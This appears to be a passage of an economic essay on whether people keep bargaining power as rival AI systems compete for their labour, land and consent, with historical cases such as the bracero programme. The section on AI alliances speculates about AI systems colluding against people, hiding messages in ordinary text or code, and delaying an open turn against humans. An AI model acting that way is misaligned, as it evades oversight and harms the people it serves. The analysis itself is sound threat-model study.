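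This calculation probably overstates how persuasive the AI would be. The volunteers were paid to take part, they talked to strangers, and they had little at stake compared with people who would live next to the building. A town's residents would also hear from friends and neighbours, and might refuse to talk to the AI.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a company that had raised £824,297 for the same charity. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. The money was real, but few people would miss £1, whereas a town's consent could affect what its houses are worth.

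The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the listeners again in September 2026. Among those who answered the questions about policy, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. Short-lived persuasion is a weak substitute for wages, since an electrician has to agree to come to work every day. But it could be enough to win a permit, which may still bind the town after its residents have changed their minds again.

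Competition might limit what persuasion can achieve. If a conversation with A made the electrician value working for A by an extra 30, A could hire her for 50 instead of 80. If B then talked to her and was equally persuasive, her pay would go back to 80. A rival that wanted the same power supply might also argue against A's data centre. The experiments did not test competing persuaders, because each listener talked to one persuader at a time. People would be most vulnerable to persuasion where only one system wanted their consent, or where the rivals had agreed to make the same case.

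### Whether AI systems would ally against people

Even when each system shelters people who flee from the other, they have a reason to stop competing. As in the original auction, A could save up to 70 by paying B not to bid, though B would now also have to send back anyone who fled from A. This deal could appeal to both systems even if they disliked each other and had different goals.

Some people who write about AI risk expect AI systems to reach such agreements more easily than human rivals do. The systems could exchange messages far faster than any person could follow, and might hide them in ordinary text or computer code. They might inspect each other's code to check that a promise was sincere. They might also jointly design a new system that pursued a mixture of their aims, and give it their resources. Systems that reason in very similar ways might even predict each other's choices well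 enough to cooperate without communicating. People could not take part on the same terms, because they can't read an AI system's aims from its code.

The argument does not depend on the more exotic of these possibilities. A village headman who tries to play two trading companies off against each other might meet each company's agent once a month, while the two agents have dinner together every week. The agents would soon know what he had told each of them, and they would have far more chances to find a bargain that leaves him out.

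The more ambitious versions are speculative. A joint successor would require AI systems to write down exactly what they want, a problem that their makers, in this scenario, failed to solve. Some software engineers doubt that AI systems would have the opportunity to conspire, because a service that handles one request and then forgets it cannot plan over time. That argument does not apply to systems that own money and honour contracts, because they must remember what they have agreed.

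In colonial history, rivals did not always combine against a weaker party. Rival empires fought one another for centuries, and many of them looked for allies among the people whose land they wanted. In North America some nations, such as the Cherokee, fared better than others, such as the Pequot, perhaps partly because of their choice of ally. But having several empires to choose from rarely left a people better off than before the empires arrived, and an alliance was worth little once the ally had lost the war or no longer needed help.

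An alliance would also have to include every serious bidder. If A and B combine but C, the third system that values the repair at 70, stays out, the electrician can still get 70. But C would have to be strong enough to protect her, because its offer doesn't help her if A and B can seize her for 25 whatever C does.

C might gain more by siding with people. It could report the other systems' plans in exchange for money, legal protection or a share of future resources. People may be able to make more credible offers than AI systems can, because they have courts that already enforce contracts, while systems planning to break the law can rely only on each other's promises. One government or company might be enough to make the offer. A system with modest wants might prefer a small, safe payment to a risky share of everything.

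This is less likely to work on a system that wants as many resources as it can get, because people would have to offer it a large share of the future and it would have to believe they would keep their promise. An alliance could also wait. While AI systems still need electricians, a general strike would hurt all of them, so they have reason to put off openly turning against people until machines can do the repairs. By then, an offer that C would accept today might be worth less to it than its place in the alliance.

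People would also have to work out which system was telling the truth. C might invent a conspiracy to get its rivals shut down, and the rivals would deny a real one. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the proportion of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners thought the persuader had lied. Those claims were about public policy, and anyone could look them up. Claims by superintelligent systems about one another's intentions would be much harder to check.

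## The view that legal rights and ownership keep their price

Much of the force and deceit that AI systems might use against people is already illegal. If courts can keep enforcing the law, people may have something to sell that doesn't depend on their skill. A robot that repairs substations removes the premium electricians earn for a scarce skill, but it doesn't weaken the bargaining position of the farmer who owns the field next door, because no buyer, however capable, can lawfully build there without his consent.

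He may still not get much for his signature. A buyer that meets a refusal can choose another site, move to another jurisdiction or try to get the law changed, so his price has a ceiling, just as the cost of a robot limits a wage:

*most a buyer will pay for consent = the smaller of what the consent adds to the project and the cost of getting round a refusal*

### One field among many, and the last field

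Suppose that A and B each want one field for a data centre, worth 100 to A and 80 to B. Twenty farmers own suitable fields, and each would sell for 10. Only two of them can make a sale, so the farmers undercut each other and the price stays near 10. A and B don't bid it up because they don't need the same field. If only one field were suitable, they would bid its price up to 80. A cheaper way of taking power to remote land would bring that price down again by making other fields suitable, but a repair robot would not.

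Suppose that A needs ten adjoining fields for a project worth 300 and has already bought nine of them for 10 each. If the owner of the tenth refuses to sell, A can only resell the other nine for 90. Completing the site is therefore worth 210 more to A than giving up, so the last owner can hold out for any price up to 210, which is 70 per cent of the project's value. If she gets the usual price of 10 plus half of the remaining gain of 200, she receives 110, while the other nine owners got 10 each for fields that were just as necessary.

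She does not need a second buyer to get this much, although one would help her. If B were assembling a site on the other side of her field and would pay 150 for it, A would have to pay at least 150. What hurts her is a way round:

| How A could manage without her agreement | Most A would pay her |
|---|---|
| It has no alternative | 210 |
| Move to an equivalent site that costs 30 more in total | 40 |
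| Build on nine fields and lose 25 of the project's value | 25 |
| Have the state force a sale at 10, with 5 in legal costs | 15 |

A could also protect itself by offering all ten owners contracts that take effect only if everybody signs. No one would then be last, but each owner could still block the project. If each asked for 40, the total would be 400, more than the project is worth, so the project would not go ahead and each owner would be left with a field worth 10.

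Economists have looked for this effect in property sales. *Land assembly* (2002), a study of redevelopment in Hong Kong, starts from theoretical work in which the owner of the last lot can charge more and developers build smaller projects when they have to buy from more owners. The premiums measured elsewhere are modest. Cunningham, in a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, found that developers in Seattle paid 18 per cent more for land that became part of a larger site. The premium may have been higher for parcels near the centre of a development than for those at the edge, which are easier to design around. Boogaerts and Goeyvaerts, of KU Leuven in Belgium, found that the last plot carried a further premium of 9 per cent. Premiums were also higher for small plots and for projects with many plots, while undeveloped land had none.

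An 18 per cent premium would give the owner of a field worth 10 only 1.8 extra, which suggests that most developers had other options. But sales records leave out owners who asked for too much and sold nothing. Boogaerts and Goeyvaerts also found that plots bought for a combined site were less likely to be redeveloped than similar plots bought singly, and holdouts may be one reason. According to an article by the American Economic Association, if holdouts block many projects in a city, dense buildings become scarce there, so a developer who does combine several lots can earn enough to pay well above the market price. Similarly, a town that agreed to host a data centre might earn more because other towns had refused.

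The law can remove the bargaining power of the last owner to sell. Many governments can force a sale through compulsory purchase, which Americans call eminent domain. According to *The Problem with the Holdout Problem*, some American states let local authorities use it for economic development, while others prohibit this. Identical fields on either side of a state line could therefore be worth very different amounts to their owners.

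AI systems might also pay to change the law. Suppose the change costs 1,000 and lets a system compel an owner to sell for 15 instead of 110, saving 95 per sale. If A plans four projects with a difficult last owner and B plans seven, A would save 380 and B 665. Neither would pay for the change alone, but together they would save 1,045. Although A and B compete for power and labour, they share an interest in weakening the right to refuse, and that interest grows each time an owner uses the right successfully.

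### When a person makes the final choice

The law also reserves some decisions for people in certain jobs. A doctor decides what to prescribe even if an AI system knows more medicine than she does. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether she could do as well with several AI advisers whose aims differ from hers as with one that shares them. Their model has no payments, so she benefits from competition by making a better decision.

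Each adviser has information the doctor lacks and cares about which treatment she chooses. The companies that make the advisers decide in advance how the advisers will converse, and the doctor knows how each one behaves. She talks to them and then chooses the treatment that seems best to her.

The main condition is that her aims lie roughly within the mix of the advisers' aims. Every outcome has a score between 0 and 1 for her and for each adviser. There must be a weighted average of the advisers' scores that, after adding a constant, is always within a small number ε of her score.

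Drug companies provide Collina and colleagues' example. Suppose that drug X would do a patient 60 units of good and drug Y 40. X's maker has built an adviser that adds 20 to the score when the doctor prescribes X and subtracts 20 when she prescribes Y, while the adviser from Y's maker does the opposite. Neither can be trusted alone, but their biases cancel:

| Doctor's choice | Doctor's score | Score for X's adviser | Score for Y's adviser | Average of the advisers |
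|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 60 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Drug Y | 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 |

Collina and colleagues prove that the doctor then gets at least what a perfectly aligned adviser would give her, minus 2ε. If a perfectly aligned adviser would bring her 0.9 and ε is 0.05, she gets at least 0.8. This holds in every equilibrium, where no adviser could do better by changing only its own behaviour. The result requires that a perfectly aligned adviser could tell her enough to identify her best choice. Collina and colleagues weaken this requirement for a user who follows simple rules and sometimes makes mistakes, and drop it for one who tries all the advisers and then uses only the best.

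The proof considers what would happen if one adviser became completely honest. The doctor would then make her best choice, whichever adviser it was. In equilibrium no adviser would gain from this, so the weighted average of their scores would not rise either. That average is almost the same as her own score, so she must already be close to her best result. In the example, if both advisers were steering her towards Y, X's adviser could raise its score from 20 to 80 by telling her the truth.

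Even collusion would not hurt her in this example. The advisers' scores add up to 120 when she prescribes X and 80 when she prescribes Y, so if they could pay each other, they would agree on X, the better drug. That depends on the two biases being equally strong. If X's maker cared much more about its sales than Y's maker did, the advisers might jointly prefer X even for patients who needed Y.

Collina and colleagues tested in several ways whether a mix of AI systems comes closer to a person's aims than any single system does. In one test, they prompted a language model to rate 1,000 moral scenarios as an ordinary person would, and used its ratings in place of a human's. They then collected ratings of the same scenarios using 100 reworded versions of the prompt. The best weighted combination had a mean squared error about 52 per cent lower than that of the best single version. When they compared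 AI ratings of films with average human ratings, the reduction was between 71 and 75 per cent. In a test using American opinion surveys, a weighted combination of nine language models' answers again matched individual respondents better than any one model did.

These tests only partly support the condition. The theorem limits the largest gap between the combination and the person's score, but the tests measured typical error, which can be small even if the gap is large in a few important cases. In the first test, the "human" was a language model and the rival systems were variations on it, although a version with distinct characters, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst, gave similar results.

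Collina and colleagues also calculated the equilibria of small games with up to six advisers. The user never did worse than the theorem predicts and usually did better. In most cases, adding just a second adviser helped her significantly.

The advisers' biases might not cancel if they all lean the same way. Both drug companies would rather sell something than nothing, so neither adviser has much reason to tell the doctor that a patient only needs rest. A town choosing between A's data centre, B's and no data centre has a similar problem. The two systems will expose each other's exaggerations, but they might not point out that the town would be better off with neither project, unless one of them would rather see nothing built than lose to its rival. To hear that argument, the town would need an adviser that wanted the site left empty.

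The guarantee also depends on the human's power to decide. Every adviser in the model gets what it wants only through the doctor's choice, which is why honesty can benefit an adviser. If the hospital let X's adviser write prescriptions itself, Y's adviser could tell the doctor the truth without affecting what was prescribed. The same would be true if the law still required her signature but she signed whatever arrived. If she really decided only one case in ten, competition between the advisers would protect only those patients.

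Collina and colleagues mention other limits. They assume that the user draws the right conclusions from everything she learns, and that the AI systems find an equilibrium that would be very hard to compute. They also treat an adviser's behaviour as fixed, which suits today's models better than systems that remember past conversations and adapt.

### Turning a premium into property

People usually sell a field or a permit once, while a worker is paid for as long as the job lasts. Both sellers and workers can invest the money and still have an income after AI systems stop needing them. So even if the competition premium disappeared, people could remain richer than if they had never received it.

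Suppose the electrician steadily earns 80 a year because A and B bid for her. She lives on 10 and invests the other 70 at the end of each year. If her savings earn 10 per cent a year, after five years she has 70 × 6.105, or about 427. A cheap robot then cuts her pay to 10. Her savings still bring in about 43 a year, so she has about 53 to live on.

| Years before the robot arrives | Savings | Yearly return | Yearly income including 10 from work |
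|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 7 | 17 |
| 2 | 147 | 15 | 25 |
| 5 | 427 | 43 | 53 |
| 8 | 801 | 80 | 90 |

After eight years she could stop working without losing any income. But this depends heavily on how much she can save and the return she earns. If she needed 40 a year to live on, five years of saving would bring in only 24 a year. If she could save the full 70 but earned 5 per cent, she would get about 19 a year.

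Many people start with much less. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42 per cent owned no shares in 2022. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in property, usually their own homes. Trammell and Patel think an ordinary house would be a poor investment in an automated economy, because it plays no part in making robots or computers.

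### Why capital might matter more

Trammell and Patel are responding to the French economist Thomas Piketty, who claimed in 2013 that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because workers and machines needed each other. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so as the rich bought more equipment, the return on it fell and wages rose. Owners of capital have received between 20 and 40 per cent of national income in developed countries.

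If robots can do all the work, this check on inequality disappears. Workers' share of income falls towards zero, as in Restrepo's model, and what people own at the start determines their income. This would make the electrician's five years of high pay much more valuable than they look, since anyone who missed them would have no later chance to earn the money to buy assets.

It would also make small differences in saving very important. Suppose two families each start with 100 and earn 10 per cent a year. One reinvests everything and the other spends half of its return. After 50 years the first has about 11,700 and the second about 1,150. Wages would once have helped the second family catch up.

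*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply on the blog Astral Codex Ten to an essay on wealth after AI takes over all labour, summarises a scenario in which everyone has equally good AI investment advice, so everyone's wealth grows at the same rate and existing inequality persists. Trammell and Patel expect the gap to widen, partly because the best investments are often closed to small savers. Private companies held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now.

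The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everybody has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, and the highest figure on record for any country is 0.63. Trammell and Patel suggest that under full automation it could settle at around 0.95, even if everybody saved at the same rate and earned the same return. They propose a steeply progressive tax on capital or its income, which would have to apply worldwide.

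### How owners could lose without a theft

Even if nobody steals anything, human owners might end up with a small share of the economy. AI systems would probably run the companies and might keep part of the profits. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes companies run by AI systems, suggests that a human owner might choose to pay the AI a salary in the form of permission to use some of the company's assets for its own goals. The paper accepts that such companies could end up controlling much of the economy, but argues that the money from automating labour has to go somewhere.

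Suppose that people own everything at first, that wealth grows by 10 per cent a year, and that AI managers keep a fifth of the return on people's capital and invest it. Human wealth then grows by 8 per cent a year. After 50 years it is 47 times larger, but people own only 40 per cent of the total, and after 200 years they own about 2.5 per cent.

Whether this matters depends on what people need to buy. Robots might make most goods very cheap, and then a shrinking share would be no hardship. Land and energy are different, because richer AI systems can bid up their price. Suppose the electrician's food, heating and rent cost 10 a year when the robot arrives, and their cost rises by 10 per cent a year along with total wealth. She spends her whole income of 53, so her savings don't grow. In the eighteenth year her bills will be more than her income. To keep up, she would have to reinvest most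 of her return, which would leave her little to live on.

Taxes could have the same effect. A government that taxed land at what it would earn as a data centre would make most homes unaffordable without singling out human owners. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain*, a question on the LessWrong forum, compares this kind of danger to some nobles making a kingdom's laws and finances so complicated that other nobles lose their position through due process instead of revolution.

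In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, the blogger Zvi argues that if AI systems can own property, they will eventually own nearly all the capital, even if everyone respects human ownership. Zvi does not think inequality among people is the main problem in such a world. A very small tax could support everyone if people keep control of the government, but otherwise the survival of people without capital depends on charity.

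### Who would enforce human ownership

Trammell and Patel's forecast requires courts to uphold human ownership for generations after people stop contributing to the economy, and their remedy requires a government that can tax the richest owners. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a tail risk that human-level AI concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions. Kulveit, in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, complains that economists often assume AI will change some quantities but leave the basic structure of society intact. Zvi makes the same complaint about property rights.

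One way to avoid relying on human police is to give AI systems a reason to keep the peace. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) describe people and AI systems under present law as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Suppose each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both attack, but if only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Salib and Goldstein propose contract and property rights for AI systems so that the two sides can trade. If trade adds 2 to what each side gets from peace, each gets 5 by holding back, and neither gains by attacking first.

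If AI systems want nothing that people can sell, their extra 2 disappears and attacking is again worth more to them than peace. In *AI rights for human safety*, an online discussion of the proposal, a reader asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that this depends largely on whether people keep an absolute or comparative advantage at producing something. The protection that trade offers may therefore weaken as wages fall.

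Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, argues in *The case for AI property rights* that human ownership could survive even if the owners did no work. He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize the roughly $1 trillion of property in Alaska, since they could change the constitution and would easily win a war. He thinks the main reason is that everybody else would fear being next and would stop investing. AI systems with property would have the same fear, he expects, and would leave human owners alone.

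Daniel Filan objected to this in the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (AXRP, 2026). He said that property rights encourage useful work, and that AI systems could respect only the property of owners who do something useful. Assadi replied that today's best AI system will one day be obsolete too, and will then be an idle owner like the humans. Filan thought AI systems might avoid this by being upgraded, which could be much harder for people.

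Assadi's main historical evidence is Russia after the revolution of 1917, when the Bolsheviks confiscated nearly all land and factories. He says industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Russia was also in a civil war, which makes it hard to know how much of the fall the confiscations caused. A more basic problem is that the Bolsheviks took property from people whose work the economy needed. AI systems that took it from idle human owners would lose none of their own workers, so the damage would have to come from fear alone.

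A rough calculation shows how much risk would deter AI systems from seizing human property. Suppose that total wealth is 1,000 and people own 400 of it. Seizing the 400 would put the AI systems' own 600 at risk, so they would gain unless it raised their chance of losing everything by more than 40 percentage points. If people owned only 50, an extra risk of just over 5 percentage points would be enough to protect them. Human owners might therefore be safer once they are a minor part of the economy. This fits Zvi's observation that governments have often confiscated the property of groups with a lot of wealth but little power.

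Assadi accepts that his argument fails if a single system dominates or if AI systems coordinate so well that none of them has to fear the others. He expects neither, and puts the chance of a sudden software-driven leap in AI ability at 5 to 10 per cent. He gives the counterexample of nineteenth-century Tasmania, where British settlers took everything from a much weaker society with which they shared no legal system. The Cherokee are a bigger problem for his argument, because they had taken up the farming that the American government encouraged and had signed treaties with it, but it still removed them from their land in the 1830s. Assadi blames racism and a lack of police to keep settlers out. He says the removal did the United States serious harm because other tribes stopped trusting its treaties, but that harm did not get the Cherokee their land back.

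*Against Coercion* also relies on AI systems for enforcement. It argues that superintelligent systems with secure rights would find a violent takeover inefficient, and that if one tried anyway, the others could match its speed and intelligence. People's property rights would then depend on enforcement that only AI systems could provide.

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, look for forms of ownership that depend less on such promises. A basic income leaves people dependent on the state. Shares would give them votes and dividends wherever a company moved. In the most extreme scheme, each citizen would own some equipment and a device that can shut it down, which would replace workers' power to strike. Trammell and Ho mention the immense risks of building such switches into vital infrastructure. They also don't think transfers to people who produce nothing are bound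 to fail, since every developed country already supports the elderly and the disabled.

The switches would also have the same weakness as the twenty fields. If a million people could each turn off one of a million identical generators, AI systems could ignore any one person, and only a large group acting together would have the power of the last landowner. The AI systems would have a strong reason to build generators without switches.

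## Earlier cases in which a scarce human input became replaceable

AI systems would want generators without switches because people could charge for their control of the switches. High wages give employers a similar reason to build machines, so if rivalry between AI systems raised the price of human cooperation, it might also shorten the time they need people.

In the original auction, a repair is worth 100 to A and 80 to B, and the only electrician, who would work for 10, earns 80. If each system could develop a robot that does the repair for 30, neither would pay her more than 30.

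| | Gain per day without the robot | Gain per day with the robot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 70 | +50 |
| B | 0 | 50 | +50 |
| Electrician | 70 | 20 | −50 |
| A, if B did not exist | 90 | 90 | 0 |

A saves 50 on its repair, and B gets a repair it previously went without. If the same shortage came up once a week and the robot cost 1,000 to develop, either system would recover the money in 20 weeks. Without a rival, A would pay the electrician only 10 and have no use for a robot that costs 30, so rivalry over the electrician can create the incentive to develop a substitute, which then ends the rivalry.

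One bidder with a robot is enough to lower her pay, so each system gains the same amount whichever of them builds it. Each would therefore prefer that the other pay for development, which could delay the robot.

Some of the incentive to build a robot comes from the shortage of electricians rather than from rivalry. If one system owned both substations, it would pay the electrician 10 to repair the more valuable one, and a robot would let it repair the other for a gain of 50. The two rivals gain 100 between them, and the extra 50 is money they would otherwise have paid her. Charging less wouldn't protect her. If she accepted 50 from A, the robot would be worth only 20 to A, but B would still have a dead substation and gain 50 by building one.

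### The end of the bracero programme

American farming provides a test of whether a shortage of workers speeds up their replacement. From 1942 to 1964, agreements between the United States and Mexico allowed American farmers to hire Mexican workers, known as braceros, for a few weeks or months at a time. At its height the programme supplied almost half a million workers a year. The Kennedy administration raised the wage farmers had to offer braceros in March 1962, and the Johnson administration ended the programme on 31 December 1964. Supporters of the change expected American farm workers to earn more. A sociologist had told Congress that extending the programme amounted to repealing the law of supply and demand.

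Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, checked whether farm wages rose after the bracero programme ended. They searched government archives for the number of Mexican workers in each state, and measured a state's exposure by the Mexican share of its seasonal farm workers in 1955. That share was above 20 per cent in six states and zero in 23. They then compared wage changes across 46 states.

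Excluding braceros should have raised wages by about 12 per cent in a state where they made up 30 per cent of seasonal workers, if farmers had changed nothing about how they farmed. If farmers had only bought more of the equipment they already used, the rise should have been about 3 per cent. The estimate for hourly wages is instead a fall of about 2.5 per cent relative to a state with no braceros, with a margin of error from a 6 per cent fall to a 1 per cent rise. Farm wages rose by roughly 14 per cent between 1964 and 1969 in states that had employed braceros and by about 21 per cent in states that had not, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *The Effects of Excluding Low-Skill Foreign Workers*.

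Clemens and colleagues explain this with a model in which farmers can choose between an old method and one that needs fewer workers. Suppose a region has 100 tomato fields and 300 pickers, and a field needs four pickers by hand or two with a machine. Farmers can harvest everything by using machines on 50 fields. If 60 pickers leave, farmers can still harvest everything by using machines on 30 more. A machine replaces two pickers, so no farmer will pay a picker more than half of what the machine costs, and the wage stays where it was. It would rise only if more than 100 pickers left, because there would then be too few pickers even with a machine in every field.

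The machine limits the picker's wage, just as the robot limits the electrician's, long before machines have replaced everybody. Clemens and colleagues note that old and new methods have coexisted for decades in industries from brewing to railways.

Tomatoes fit the model well. Harvesting machines that roughly doubled each worker's output had been available since the late 1950s, but few farmers bought them. Californian growers, who relied heavily on braceros, switched to them rapidly once the programme ended, while Ohio growers, who had employed almost no braceros, did not. Choices' *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce* reports that opponents sued the University of California in 1979 for using public funds to develop the machine. Government funding can produce a substitute even when each buyer would rather leave the cost to others.

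Farmers had no comparable machine for crops such as lettuce, strawberries and asparagus. Clemens and colleagues examined six such crops, and five had large and lasting falls in output in the states that had relied on braceros. A shortage of people can therefore lead buyers to give up the work instead of paying more for it. The electrician would face the same problem if A decided that a substation was not worth repairing.

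Clemens and colleagues found that representatives of the states that relied on braceros supported the programme to the end, which suggests that farmers still needed the workers when Congress ended it. Border arrests did not rise much in the following years, so unauthorised migrants do not seem to have taken the braceros' places.

The economist Robert Kaestner argued in *Revisiting the Bracero Guest Worker Reforms* (2020) that the study had significant data problems. Clemens, Lewis and Postel replied in *Comment on Kaestner, "Revisiting the Bracero Guest Worker Reforms"* (2020) that he had not reanalysed their data, that the original paper already contained the checks he wanted, and that newer evidence supported their explanation. Collins, Dempsey and colleagues reanalysed the data in *A Reproducibility Assessment of "Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy"* (2026) and found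 no compelling reason to reject the result, but warned that the margins of error were too wide to show that the effect was precisely zero.

The warning matters most for employment. One of the original estimates implies that a state with 30 per cent braceros ended up with about 9 per cent fewer American seasonal workers than it would otherwise have had, but the margin of error runs from about a third fewer to nearly a quarter more. The evidence against a large rise in wages is stronger than the evidence that Americans got no extra work.

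### New inventions as well as old machines

The tomato harvester already existed when the bracero programme ended. An AI system that needed an electrician might have to invent a replacement, which is harder than buying one. San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, studied whether the end of the programme also led to new inventions. He searched the text of American patents by computer for the names of 16 crops, and counted patents on harvesting and mowing from 1948 to 1985. The crops differed in how much they relied on foreign workers, who did 55 per cent of the seasonal work on lettuce in 1964 but only 2 per cent on tobacco.

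For each additional percentage point of a crop's labour that was foreign, the number of patents related to that crop rose by about 3.3 per cent after the programme ended. A crop with a foreign share one standard deviation higher, or about 16 points, gained nearly three extra patents a year, compared with an earlier average of four. The effect peaked within three or four years and lasted at least 15. San thinks inventors already had some of these ideas nearly ready, but that the long duration suggests new inventions too. The estimated effect was somewhat larger when he used only the part of each crop's foreign share that depended on how close to Mexico farmers grew it.

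San's patent results show that inventors responded to the shortage, but not how quickly they could replace the missing workers. A crop can attract many patents while people continue to pick it by hand.

San also found that farm values fell more in the counties that had depended most on braceros, but only within the states that took part in the programme. Losing these workers gave farmers a reason to buy machines but left them worse off. The auction example predicts this for a buyer who can hire people cheaply.

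San also infers that replacement by AI might slow down as it spreads, because people who lose their jobs will look for others, which lowers wages and makes the next round of automation less profitable. Once a robot that costs 30 has cut the electrician's pay to 30, a better robot that costs 25 saves only another 5 per repair. But B's problem was the lack of a working substation, not the electrician's pay, and low wages do little to discourage a system from automating when it cannot find anybody to hire.

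The bracero case applies to AI systems most directly on price. It shows that workers may gain little from a shortage if buyers already have a substitute, even one they have hardly used. The case is less informative about rivalry, because the government removed workers from many farmers at once and the number of farmers bidding stayed about the same. American farm workers could also leave for other jobs, so the lowest wage they would accept did not depend on tomatoes.

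### The Mississippi flood of 1927

The 1927 Mississippi flood caused a similar labor shortage in the American South. White planters in the Mississippi Delta relied on poorly paid Black workers and sharecroppers, and tried to keep them with both threats and offers of protection. When the river broke its levees in 145 places and covered 26,000 square miles, the Red Cross set up refugee camps, but planters effectively ran them, and guards beat people who tried to leave. Many Black families still moved to Chicago and other northern cities.

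*When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) compares changes between 1900 and 1970 in 163 counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee, according to how much of their land flooded in 1927 and allowing for differences that existed before then. Between 1920 and 1930, the Black share of the population fell by 14 per cent in flooded counties relative to others, and it did not recover. In census records that follow individuals, Black residents of flooded counties were about 14 percentage points more likely to leave their county during the decade, and 7 points more likely to leave the South.

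Planters then used more machinery. The value of farm machinery in flooded counties had returned to its previous path by 1930 and was substantially higher than elsewhere by 1940. The estimates imply about one extra tractor for every 25 farms in 1940 and about one for every six by 1954. By 1940, the value of crops per resident was about 45 per cent higher than it would have been without the flood.

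If planters had bought modern machines only to replace equipment the flood destroyed, the gap should have opened immediately and closed as other counties replaced their own equipment. Instead it grew for decades. Hornbeck and Naidu also compared counties near other large southern rivers, which did not flood, with counties further away, and found no similar loss of Black residents or increase in machinery. They are more cautious about the later decades, when other changes in the South could have affected the two groups differently.

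Before the flood, cheap labour had delayed the use of existing machines. Tractors could prepare and cultivate the land, but nobody had a practical way to pick cotton by machine. A planter who needed a family to pick cotton in the autumn usually hired them for the whole year, so a tractor that did their spring work saved him little. If AI systems need people for one essential task, they may likewise have little reason to automate the rest of those people's work. That protection would disappear once a machine could do the essential task, as happened when planters adopted the mechanical cotton picker.

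There are no wage figures for individual counties, so it is unclear how much the workers who stayed gained. Higher output per person is consistent with higher pay but does not prove it, and white workers moved into the flooded counties, which would have held wages down. Land values did not rise immediately and planters tried to stop people from leaving, which both suggest that planters did not expect to profit from the change.

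The people who left probably gained the most from their departure, although they had lost a great deal in the flood. Cotton-picking machines in the Delta could not take away a job in Chicago. AI might remove this escape if it could also do the work in Chicago. The closest equivalent would then be income from property that people had bought while their pay was high.

### Soldiers and the right to vote

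States have also competed in ways that made ordinary people valuable. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) collected data on the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They argue that railways made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century because governments could move and supply far more men, and that accurate long-range weapons made such armies less useful in the late twentieth century, which reduced the demand for soldiers.

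Onorato and colleagues find little evidence that the French Revolution was a turning point in the size of armies. Eloranta and Hoffman, however, conclude in *Cliometric Approaches to War* that the Revolutionary and Napoleonic wars changed the nature of warfare. Both can be right if the wars changed how armies fought more than how many people they mobilised.

Unlike A and B, rival states did not usually bid for the same people. A French conscript could not offer his services to Prussia, and his own government could force him to serve. Rivalry made him more valuable to France but did not bring him a competing offer. If soldiers gained from the rivalry, they did so mostly through politics.

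*War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) explains why rulers might have given conscripts the vote. Conscripts win wars only if they fight hard, and they fight harder if they expect to benefit from victory. A ruling elite can promise them money, but it may break the promise once the war is over. If it gives them the vote instead, they can secure their share themselves. In the model, the elite extends the vote when the foreign threat is moderate. A small threat does not justify any concession, while a very serious one makes promises of money believable, presumably because the elite will need its soldiers again.

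Before 1918 about four in ten British men could not vote. That year Parliament extended the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to younger men who had served in the First World War. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men too young to vote. Eighteen-year-olds kept the vote after the draft ended in 1973.

The link between conscription and the vote is far from complete. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, in peacetime and without asking them to fight. Black Americans served in both world wars, yet many in the South could not vote until the 1960s. Workers' movements and fear of revolution also pushed governments to extend the vote, and wars often strengthened both, so their effects are hard to separate from that of conscription.

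### Taxes on the rich

Scheve and Stasavage later studied taxation in twenty countries over two centuries, in their book *Taxing the Rich* (2016). They argue that high inequality alone does not lead governments to tax the rich heavily. Voters support such taxes when they think the state has favoured the rich, and mass warfare gave them a strong reason to think so. If the state conscripted poor men to fight while the owners of factories made money from the war, high taxes on those owners seemed a fair way to share the sacrifice. American income tax rates follow this pattern for most of the century:

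| Year | Top rate of US federal income tax | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1915 | 7% | Before the country entered the First World War |
| 1918 | 77% | Mass army |
| 1925 | 25% | Peace and a small army |
| 1932 | 63% | Economic depression and a small army |
| 1944 | 94% | Mass army |
| 1963 | 91% | Peacetime draft |
| 1988 | 28% | Volunteer forces |
| 2026 | 37% | Volunteer forces |

The rate for 1932 shows that taxes could be high without a mass army. The top rate stayed above 90 per cent for most of the two decades after 1945. Its fall in the 1980s had other causes too, including a change in economic ideas. Scheve and Stasavage think the argument from shared sacrifice lost its force as wars came to need fewer people. The timing in the table is consistent with this but cannot prove it.

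Voting rights have lasted better than high taxes on the rich. A legislature can change a tax rate in any year, so supporters of a high rate have to keep winning the argument for it. Taking away people's votes is harder, because they can use those votes to resist. Public services with many users have also lasted. Britain set up its National Health Service in 1948 and has kept it since it stopped calling up conscripts in 1960.

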